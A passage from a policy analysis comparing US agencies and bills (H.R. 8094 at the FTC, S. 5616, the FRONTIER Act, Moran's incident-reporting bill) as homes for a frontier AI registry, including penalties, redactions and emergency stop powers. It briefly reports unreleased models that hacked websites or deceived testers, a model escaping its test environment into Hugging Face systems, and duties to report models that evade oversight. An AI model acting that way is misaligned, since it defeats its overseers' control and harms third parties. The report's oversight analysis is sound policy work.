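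The FTC would have a year to write the detailed rules, which would take effect 90 days later, so the first filings could arrive about 15 months after the bill became law. Companies would have to describe where their training data came from, how much there was and how they managed it. They would also report the computing power they used, the model's intended purposes and known risks, its version and release date, and how they respond to accidents. They would have to give the model's results on standard benchmarks and the precautions for handling dangerous questions, including those about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure.

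Most of this information would be public. Each company would post it on its own website in plain language, and the FTC would host a central website with much the same information in a form that software can read. Companies would also give the FTC information that the public would not see, such as details that could help someone attack the model.

The FTC would have to consult NIST's director when writing the rules, changing the thresholds and reviewing the requirements each year, and the two agencies would jointly write a template for small companies. NIST would have no veto, and the bill gives it no right to read the confidential filings.

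The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned about ordinary users. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) justified it by citing the harm that inaccurate or biased answers can do in health care, lending, housing and law enforcement. AI companies had a different reason to want a similar law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that they would prefer one federal transparency rule to separate ones in California, New York and Colorado.

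### How close the bill comes to a registry

The FTC's central website would work as a public register of models on the market, where a buyer could look up who made a model, roughly how large it is and how it performed in tests. This is much closer to what Hadfield and colleagues proposed than the FRONTIER Act's register of developers is.

The bill's register would still miss the models that worry registry advocates most. The duties fall on companies that provide the use of a model, so a developer that trains one and keeps it in-house would have none. Nobody would have to announce a training run or report a computing cluster. The bill also exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. If the term came to include models whose weights anyone can download, the register would omit models that developers cannot withdraw after release.

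The rule on redactions is a bigger problem. In both confidential and public filings, a company may black out whatever it must to protect its own security, public safety or national security, as long as it briefly identifies and justifies each deletion. If a developer found that its model could help design a pathogen, it could tell the FTC that a finding exists but withhold the finding itself. Under the 2024 BIS rule, the government would have received those results. Congress could fix this by allowing redactions only in the public version.

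### What the example developer would owe

The bill would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, which would let the FTC seek fines. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The figure normally rises each January, but the White House budget office told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts for 2026, according to another agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

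Under the FTC Act, each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. If the example developer released its model and filed nothing for 100 days, the maximum fine would be $5,308,800. That is 0.27 percent of what it spent on AI, or about a quarter of one year's revenue. The FTC could argue that failing to file and failing to publish are separate violations, which would double the maximum to about $10.6 million, roughly a tenth of the minimum under S. 2938.

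The actual fine would probably be far smaller. The bill gives small businesses three months without penalties once they become covered, and it uses the federal definition of a small business, which for software companies depends mainly on annual revenue, with a limit in the tens of millions of dollars. A company earning $20 million a year could qualify despite having spent $2 billion on AI, unless a larger firm controls it. If it did, only about ten of the 100 days would count, and the maximum fine would fall to roughly $500,000. Congress could avoid this by measuring size by spending as well as revenue, as the FRONTIER Act does.

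At least 14 days before taking any action, the FTC would also have to tell the company that the law covers it. That is fair to a firm that misread the thresholds, but it means the FTC must find the company first. To seek fines, the FTC must then offer the case to the Justice Department, and it can sue in its own name only if the department does not take the case within 45 days.

### What the FTC can already do

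Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to file reports about their business without suspecting them of wrongdoing. The commissioners vote on a set of questions, the staff sends each company an order, and the company answers in writing by a deadline. The FTC cannot publish trade secrets from the answers, but it can publish a study based on them.

In September 2025 the FTC voted 3-0 to send such orders to seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from users' attention and what they do with the contents of conversations. The companies had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land. Under its previous chair, Lina Khan, the FTC questioned Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships with one another.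 The agency still uses this power regularly. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to explain how they set personalized prices.

The statute allows annual reports as well as one-off ones, so in principle the commissioners could order every frontier developer to describe its models once a year without a new law. In the 1970s the FTC made several hundred large manufacturers file annual reports on each line of their business, and a federal appeals court upheld the program after the companies sued.

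A registry built on section 6(b) would have several limits. An agency needs the White House budget office's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies, which may be why these orders went to five, seven and nine. A registry could need that approval, since BIS expected up to 15 companies to be over its thresholds. As with a BIS subpoena, the FTC would also have to know about a company before ordering it to report. The penalty for ignoring an order is small, at most $698 a day, and starts only 30 days after the FTC declares the company in default. Even if all 100 days counted against the example developer, it would owe $69,800.

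The FTC's other main power, under section 5 of the same act, is to take action against unfair or deceptive practices, which it investigates by sending civil subpoenas to particular companies. On October 14, 2026, it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI after incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. A source told Curi that the FTC also plans to make top executives testify.

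These subpoenas could give the FTC more revealing information about two developers than any registry would contain. But the FTC issued them because something had already gone wrong and because the companies are famous. A company that says nothing about its model usually hasn't deceived anyone, so section 5 cannot easily be used to require registration.

Section 5 also carries few financial penalties. The FTC normally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains. It can seek fines when a company breaks an FTC rule or an earlier order. For decades it partly made up for this limit by asking federal judges to order refunds along with injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a $1.27 billion judgment against a payday lender, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section of the FTC Act that authorizes injunctions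 does not authorize refunds. The FTC can still win refunds for breaches of its rules, or by first completing a case inside the agency and then proving in court that the company acted dishonestly or fraudulently.

The loss of refunds matters little for a registry, because a missing form rarely costs a customer money. The ban on first-time fines is a serious problem. Without a statute like H.R. 8094, the FTC could order a developer that lied about its model to stop, but could fine it only if it lied again.

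### Money, staff and the registers it already runs

The FTC's budget was about $425 million in fiscal 2025, more than 40 times what Congress gave CAISI for the following year. But the FTC enforces about 80 statutes, so its budget averages roughly $5 million per statute. In May 2025 Ferguson told a House hearing that the agency needed more resources, and members of both parties seemed willing to provide them, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The administration nonetheless requested about $384 million for fiscal 2026, a cut of around a tenth. That would have paid for about 1,100 staff, down from about 1,300 at the start of 2025.

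Most FTC employees are lawyers, economists and investigators. In 2023 the agency created a small Office of Technology, whose engineers and data scientists help the lawyers understand companies' products. They could check whether a company's software matches its privacy claims, but judging a test of whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent takes different training. H.R. 8094 would add to their work by requiring the FTC to send a technically proficient adviser to small and new companies during their three-month grace period, but it authorizes no money for this.

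The FTC has experience running registries. Its best-known one, the National Do Not Call Registry, dates from 2003 and holds more than 250 million phone numbers. People add their own numbers, and telemarketers must check the list and avoid calling anyone on it. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists the rule behind the registry among those that carry the $53,088 fine.

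The Do Not Call list shows that the FTC can handle an enormous database, but it is a poor template for a registry of frontier models. People join the list voluntarily for their own protection, whereas AI developers would be required to register. Legitimate companies stopped calling the numbers on the list, but illegal robocallers, often based abroad, ignored it, and the FTC is still pursuing them. Frontier developers are much easier to find than robocallers because they need expensive hardware.

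The premerger notification program is a closer match. Companies planning a large merger must file confidential documents with the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing the deal. The FTC decides which documents they must supply, and a company that closes without filing faces the same maximum penalty of $53,088 a day. The FTC handles roughly two thousand deals a year, so 15 AI developers filing quarterly would be a light load by comparison. Merger files contain some of the most sensitive business information in the country, and companies routinely trust the FTC with them.

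Filings on dangerous capabilities would need stronger protection than merger files. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FTC (2026) described building new security safeguards just to protect victims' data under a law against non-consensual intimate images. It could presumably build stronger ones for AI filings, but DOE and the NSA already have them.

### The Supreme Court and the commissioners

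Until recently, the strongest argument for the FTC was its independence, because the President could dismiss its five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms, only for cause. In theory, a new administration could not order the FTC to stop collecting filings or to be lenient with a favored company.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended FTC commissioners' protection from removal in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the justices held, six to three, that the protection violates the separation of powers. They also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

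Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. He considered the FTC executive because it writes binding rules, judges cases inside the agency and sues companies in federal court. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling unsettles more than a century of practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the President can now probably remove members of dozens of other commissions at will too. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal on the same day.

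The ruling leaves some room for a body that only gathers information. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress, and declined to say exactly where executive power ends. A registry keeper that recorded filings and reported to Congress might therefore still have members protected from removal, but one that could fine the example developer almost certainly could not. Whether to grant enforcement powers matters most for a new commission. H.R. 8094 relies on the FTC's full powers, so it would put the registry under the President's control.

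The FTC was already aligning itself with the White House before the ruling. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, over the dissent of Ferguson, then a commissioner. After Trump returned to office, the FTC set the settlement order aside, partly because it would burden AI innovation, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. Ferguson and a fellow Republican, Mark Meador, said at a Senate hearing that they would accept being fired by a future Democratic president, according to Tech Policy Press.

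Branch (2026) points out in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that, days after the ruling, the FTC released a proposed policy statement on AI that closely follows the administration's agenda. The FTC argued that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its model's answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. Ferguson said the final policy should advance the President's goal of American dominance in AI.

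H.R. 8094 would have companies describe how closely a model follows a published specification of its intended behavior. This information is useful to buyers, who want to know how a product should behave. But the FTC would hold it while also threatening to sue over political bias, and a President could fire any commissioner who refused to bring the case. That is uncomfortably close to what Loesel fears, an administration that asks a company why its model disagrees with federal policy.

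Ferguson also now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body with no authority from Congress, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. In October the force told AI companies to report incidents immediately. It cannot punish companies that do not report, but the FTC can subpoena them.

Congress could restore some independence by other means. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority that includes at least one minority-party vote. For a registry, such a rule might apply to sharing confidential filings or dropping a penalty case. But a President who wanted the registry to fail could leave the minority seats empty, and the rule would then paralyze the registry. *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, a Law360 article by lawyers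 at Wiley, predicts that FTC enforcement will change more with each administration. On this test, the FTC now looks much like the Commerce Department.

### Consumer protection and catastrophic risk

Critics of an FTC registry can argue that consumer protection is the wrong framework for weapons and loss of control. The law covers companies that mislead their customers or cause them a substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid. Most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would not be customers, and a model used only in-house has no customers. A registry is also meant to warn officials before anyone is hurt.

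The military side would be even harder for the FTC, because it has no role in intelligence work or classified weapons testing. It could hire cleared staff, but it would have almost no existing capacity to build on.

Supporters can answer that the FTC has far more experience of taking large technology companies to court than any other candidate. It obtained $2.5 billion from Amazon in 2025 and $425 million from Equifax in 2019, the same year Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC order.

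The October subpoenas also suggest that consumer protection law reaches further than critics assume. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, writes that prosecutors may struggle to apply criminal hacking laws when AI agents break into other companies' systems, but that consumer protection liability extends to what a company's agents do. However, Gold (2026), in *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*, reported doubts about how deep the investigation would go, given the administration's light touch.

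The FTC's court record supports making it the registry's enforcer more than its keeper. Each of those big wins rested on a specific statute, rule or earlier order, so Congress would have to write the registry duty into law before the FTC could win similar cases over AI. The FTC also loses cases, as it did in November 2025, when a federal judge ruled against it almost five years after it sued to break up Meta. A case over a missing registration would be much simpler than a monopoly case and would not need famous litigators. The FTC's skill would matter most when a company files something false, because its lawyers work on deception cases every day.

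Developers might also hesitate to share information with the FTC because it enforces competition law. In September 2026 Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A registry filing that described a shared safety test or a large computing deal could interest his antitrust lawyers as much as his consumer protection staff. Congress could forbid the use of filings in antitrust enforcement, as it would have to do at NIST to protect voluntary testing.

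If the FTC only penalized false or missing filings, it would need to hold dangerous details only about the models of companies it was suing. The FRONTIER Act gives that enforcement work to the Attorney General instead.

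## A new office inside the Commerce Department

Congress could create a new office in the Commerce Department to run the registry, instead of giving it to BIS or NIST. Five senators drafted a bill for such an office in December 2024. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would also create one, with a register of developers and the power to stop dangerous models, but the bill gives the office almost no resources.

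### The AI Safety Review Office

The four senators who proposed a licensing framework in April 2024 had listed four possible homes for an oversight body. That December, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, they chose the Commerce Department. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would put the work in a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there instead of an existing bureau.

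The office would open within 180 days under an Under Secretary with national security experience, whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. Eight agencies, including DOE, BIS, NIST and the NSA, would each lend it at least one employee for at least a year. The Under Secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on pay and appointment, and would need experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The bill authorized $50 million, five times what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026. Borrowing staff from several agencies is a practical answer to the complaint that no single agency has the right mix of people.

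The reports required by S. 5616 would together form a registry, though the bill does not mention one. Owners of data centers with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second would report where the centers are. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would report how they had met the office's standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity. Before releasing a model, a company would run the office's evaluation and submit the results with a written notice. These requirements would address only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

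The bill drops parts of the senators' April framework. They had wanted developers to give notice before training, but the bill does not require it. It also covers only models that are "accessible to users in the United States", so a model that a company kept in-house would probably fall outside it. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of foreign customers but not American ones, which removes the best way to catch an American developer that files nothing.

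The Under Secretary would have had up to 90 days to review a model and could have prohibited its release, with an explanation. The company could have asked for another review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary, either of which could have taken 90 more days. The bill bars the release of a prohibited model but does not expressly require the company to wait during the review. The Secretary could have added that requirement by regulation.

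Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. For other breaches, the Under Secretary could fine a company up to $1 million a day. If the example developer released its model and told the office nothing for 100 days, it could owe $100 million, which is 5 percent of the $2 billion it spent on AI.

The senators introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, and it died with that Congress two weeks later.

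### Who would register under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had published the Great American AI Act draft in June 2026, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In the release from Trahan's office, supporters pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week. The model was OpenAI's, and it had reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

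The FRONTIER Act sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer has also, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

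Only the large and very large developers have to register. Every frontier developer has to publish reports on the models it releases and tell the government about serious safety incidents.

A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. The example developer, with $60 million in revenue, passes. If it had earned $49 million, it would stay off the register, and so would a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing. The spending test keeps small firms with modest AI budgets from having to register. Dropping the revenue test for registration would bring in rich newcomers that have no customers yet.

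The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme, must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms when setting the thresholds, but if a model trained with 10^25 operations became as dangerous as today's largest models, only Congress could lower them to cover it.

### The disclosure statement

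Registration is in section 4(k). It would start a year after the law passed, or 90 days after a company first qualified as large, whichever came later. From then on, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, "in whole or in part", without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement has four parts:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
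- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in the United States
- its major owners
- the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom must handle official inquiries

The ownership rules differ for private and public companies. A private company would name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did at any time in the previous five years. That would show officials whether a foreign fund or a rival technology company had a large stake in a laboratory. A company that is publicly traded, or whose parent is, would name only owners of 50 percent or more. Many would name nobody, because few large listed companies have an owner that big.

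A company would renew its statement every year, or sooner if the information changed materially or it transferred ownership of a frontier model. A transfer is the only event in a model's life that would lead to a new filing, and even then the statement has no line that identifies the model.

The Under Secretary would charge fees that cover the cost of running the register, and publish a list of the companies that had filed, without their contact details. The bill does not specify whether the list should also show who owns each company. Even a list of names alone has some use for enforcement, because a competitor, journalist or state official could notice that a well-known developer was missing.

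The Under Secretary would design the form but could not easily add questions to it, because the bill fixes what the form must identify. In 2024, by contrast, BIS left itself free to ask about anything related to safety or national security. If officials at the new office needed to know how many models each company had above the threshold, they would have to find authority to ask in another section of the bill.

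The bill also states no ground on which the Under Secretary could reject a complete statement or suspend a company's registration, so it requires registration but not licensing. Hadfield and colleagues wanted to make it illegal for customers to use an unregistered model, but the bill does not do this.

### Reports on individual models

A frontier developer would have to publish a report on its own website by the time it released a new or substantially modified model. The report would give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on the model. It would also describe the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. The reports would have to be machine-readable, so someone could collect them into a rough catalogue of released models, but the bill does not assign that task to anyone.

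The report would not have to include much of what McKernon and colleagues wanted developers to file, including how many parameters the model has, how much computing power its training took, what data it was trained on and which hardware it runs on. Without those details, an official could not compare models by scale or check whether a company had been right to treat another model as below the threshold.

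A company could redact its report to protect trade secrets, its security or the public, but it would have to explain each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full version. This rule is better than the one in the FTC bill, H.R. 8094, which would let a company withhold a dangerous finding even from the government. A company that released a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons could delay publishing its report if it gave the Under Secretary a copy by the time of release.

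The office would also learn about unreleased models. Each large developer would have to report to it at least every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepted, summarizing the catastrophic risks from models used internally. This requirement goes well beyond the plan of McKernon and colleagues.

The register would therefore be simple to run, but the office would also hold files that are much harder to handle, including unredacted risk findings, quarterly summaries and incident reports. Under the bill, only staff who need the incident reports and summaries could see them, and the Under Secretary would have to protect them from theft. The bill does not give the office a secure building, a classified network or staff with security clearances.

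### What the example developer would owe

The penalty is a fixed $10,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement, giving false information in one, or failing to pay fees. The US Attorney General could sue to collect it, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the incident reports.

If the example developer filed nothing for 100 days, it would owe $1 million, or 0.05 percent of the $2 billion it spent on AI. That is 100 times the maximum fine under the BIS rule but about a fifth of the maximum under the FTC bill. This assumes the company's 90-day grace period had already run out. If it first qualified as large on the first of the 100 days, only ten of them would count, and it would owe $100,000.

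Other breaches of section 4, such as failing to publish a report on a released model or hiding an incident, carry fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

| What the company failed to do | Fine per day | Total over 100 days | Share of its $2 billion AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement | $10,000 | $1 million | 0.05% |
| Publish a report on a model it released | Up to $1 million | Up to $100 million | 5% |
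| Obey an emergency order to stop a model | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 billion | 50% |

The gap between the fines makes some sense, because a missing address is less serious than a hidden danger. But private companies must also name their owners in the disclosure statement. A company that wanted to hide an investor could lie about its ownership for a year and owe $3.65 million, which a firm spending billions could easily pay.

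The wording of the larger fine covers any violation of "this section", which includes the registration rules. A prosecutor could therefore ask for $1 million a day over a missing statement. A court would probably apply the specific $10,000 fine, since otherwise Congress would have had no reason to write it. The drafters should make clear which fine they meant to apply.

The ban on operating without a statement would matter more than the $10,000. The Attorney General, or a participating state attorney general, could ask a court for an injunction enforcing section 4, and a judge could then order the company to stop training and selling its model until it filed. Any sensible company would give the government its address rather than shut down its main product, so the threat should be enough for companies that officials know about. The new office would have no better way than NIST of finding the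 others.

If the example developer never released the model, it would owe no public report on it, but it would still have to register, publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire an outside auditor and send in the quarterly summaries.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called this provision unique. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by giving weapons help that the public cannot get elsewhere, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,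 or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary would have to start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate to wait. It would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but could choose the hearing officer.

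A final order would need a written finding that the risk exists. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. A model could therefore be off for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. The Secretary would also have to lift an order once the company met its conditions, send every order to Congress within three days, and publish final orders.

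Only the federal district court in Washington could hear a challenge to an order, and except on constitutional claims, it could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the company might never get a ruling on whether the order was lawful. That is harsh, but an order that a judge could freeze within hours would be of little use against a model that was helping someone attack a power grid.

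Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic complained that the June 2026 export directive against its models did not specify the security concern. A section 8 order would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and list the conditions for lifting the order. But the Secretary could avoid these rules by issuing an export directive and giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology away from a foreign army.

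### Why a power to stop models changes the choice of keeper

Keeping a list of companies and addresses takes little more than clerical skill. The choice of department matters far more once that department can also shut down a model, for at least four reasons.

The disclosure statement makes more sense as part of an emergency power than as a source of knowledge about AI. An emergency order takes effect when an official serves it on the developer, and it also binds the developer's affiliates, so officials need to know whom to contact urgently and which companies are affiliated. But the emergency power covers every frontier developer, while the register covers only the large ones. Officials would have no contact list for the smaller developers, which they know least about.

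Someone also has to judge whether a danger is real. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary, but not DOE's weapons scientists, the NSA or CAISI. The Under Secretary could not block an order. The Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any. Placing the registry alongside CAISI's testers or DOE's laboratories would put the decision closer to people who could tell a serious finding from a false alarm.

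Developers would also write their reports with the stop power in mind. A company's unredacted findings would go to an official who advises the person able to close its business for 45 days without a judge's approval. BIS would have had the same problem. Making it illegal to hide an incident helps, but a company can still choose not to look very hard for incidents.

*Trump v. Slaughter* adds a legal reason to separate the register from the emergency orders. After that ruling, officials who only gather information might keep some protection from dismissal, but one who can halt a company's product almost certainly could not. Separation is therefore the better choice if Congress wants a registry that outlasts a change of President, though Congress has good reason to keep the two together and accept political control if it wants fast action in a crisis.

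The duty to pass on warnings would be narrow. A very large developer would have to hire a licensed, independent verification organization to assess its safety practices. That private organization would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. No one would have that duty for the example developer, whose incident reports would go to the Under Secretary.

### One line for an Under Secretary

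The bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, which adds only that the Secretary appoints this official. Critics noticed at once how little that was for someone with so much to do. Within 180 days of the law's passage, the Under Secretary would have to:

- issue minimum requirements for developers' safety plans
- write licensing rules for the independent verification organizations
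- define which changes to a model or a safety plan are large enough to trigger new duties
- open confidential channels for reports on incidents and on catastrophic risk

The office would then issue licences, keep the register, review every incident report from developers and report to Congress each year. BIS, which already had staff, took about ten months after Biden's 2023 order to propose one reporting rule.

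Unlike the other Under Secretaries of Commerce, this one would not need the Senate's approval, so senators would have no chance to question the appointee about AI or ties to the industry. The Secretary could fill the post quickly, which matters with such short deadlines, but could also remove the appointee quickly, as the turnover at CAISI has shown.

The bill authorizes no money. The registration fees may cover only the cost of the register, not the cost of writing rules, licensing or reading incident reports. If running the register cost $300,000 a year and 15 companies filed, each would pay $20,000, and the office's other work would still have no funding. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI to do much the same work.

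The Under Secretary would also have no special hiring authority, unlike the officials in charge under S. 5616 and the June draft. On the ordinary federal pay scale, the office would struggle to recruit people who could interpret tests of a model's biological knowledge.

The last complaint is that the office could not investigate, because it would have no subpoena power and no right to inspect a company's premises. This matters less for very large developers, since the Under Secretary could order extra assessments and demand the assessors' full reports and supporting material. For other developers, the office would depend on what they sent in. The Secretary could perhaps ask BIS to use its powers under the Defense Production Act to question a silent company, since BIS and the office would be in the same department, but the bill does not provide for this.

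The bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, which could partly make up for this. An engineer at the example developer could tell the office about an accident the company had hidden. But the sponsors left out the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, so the engineer could be fired for reporting it.

On November 19, 2026, Trahan answered the criticism with a plan for an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. The plan would give the office a proper name and its head a public hearing. It would also slow the start, because a nominee may wait months for a vote while an acting official writes the rules. Assistant secretaries usually rank below under secretaries, so the new head might have less influence with the Secretary in a dispute over an emergency order. Senate confirmation would not give the office funding for staff or subpoena power.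 S. 5616 dealt with money and hiring in a few short clauses, which Trahan and Obernolte could copy almost word for word.

### Investigators at Commerce

A month before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote a bill that includes the investigative powers theirs lacks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in its June 23 text, also gives the work to the Secretary of Commerce but does not create a new office.

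This bill is separate from S. 5616, which Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas cosponsored, and works differently. The Secretary would have 180 days to decide by regulation which models and developers could pose significant risks, with no fixed threshold in computing operations. The government would draw up the list of companies itself, whereas the FRONTIER Act's list would consist of companies that had come forward. The Secretary could miss a developer nobody had heard of, but could also name one that had never filed anything.

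A covered developer would have seven days to report accidents and certain discoveries. It would have to tell the Secretary if its model tried to evade human oversight, could give real help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, or could greatly speed up AI research without prompting. It would also have to report near misses in which only luck or someone else's action prevented the harm. These reports would contain much of what registry advocates want to know about dangerous capabilities, but only after a company had noticed them.

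To enforce this, the Secretary could issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony, inspect records and, after offering a hearing, impose fines of up to $2 million a day. The example developer would owe nothing if it had found nothing reportable, but if it learned that its model could help build a biological weapon and did not report it for 100 days, it would be 93 days late and could owe as much as $186 million.

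Moran's bill would also bar any government from using a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Unlike H.R. 9363, it also makes an exception for responding to a danger to national security or public safety.

### Outlines from the autumn of 2026

The members behind the ATOMIC Act and the FTC's transparency bill have since moved closer to the FRONTIER Act. On November 19, the same day as Trahan's announcement, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models,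 but does not name an agency to carry them out. Beyer said the three were still taking advice on the text and working with the committees that have jurisdiction, which may choose the agency.

The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act differ on state law. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The ban would also cover state registration requirements related to catastrophic risk, so if the federal register left out a wealthy laboratory with no revenue, no state could require it to register for the same purpose.

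Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed her own frontier AI framework that autumn. Londono (2026) argued in the Cato Institute post *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that any federal framework must override state laws, because a patchwork of rules would be costly and confusing. Uniform rules spare companies duplicate filings, but they also make it more important that Congress gives the one remaining registry to an agency with staff and money.

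Another House bill, from July, focuses on the power to stop models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, it would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut a model down and would let regulators respond in steps, for instance by throttling a model before halting it. Defying a shutdown order could cost $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. But the bill generally covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems built with more than $100 million in computing power, so the example developer, with revenue of $20 million a year, would be exempt.

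### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and its sponsors were still changing it in November. In late August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September committee vote and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill's July text would require a company to report a model's escape within 72 hours but sets no standard for the test environment.

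Any bill that has not passed dies when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, as the sponsors of S. 5616 would have had to do in 2025. According to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, Democrats take over the majority in January, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, hopes they will give more attention to consumer protection. Trahan's Office of AI Security would have to compete with that priority for a place in the new Congress's first AI bill and for the money that the July text left out.

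## A new agency outside the existing departments

In May 2023, two months before Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could take a licence away. Microsoft published a similar request nine days later. Its plan would have developers notify the agency before starting a large training run, which is most of what a registry needs. IBM's witness at the hearing preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. Google soon took the same view, with NIST as the regulators' technical adviser.

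Congress has not created an AI agency. Lawmakers have proposed commissions and a cabinet department, while AI companies have moved toward a private body that they would fund.

### The licensing body and the digital commissions

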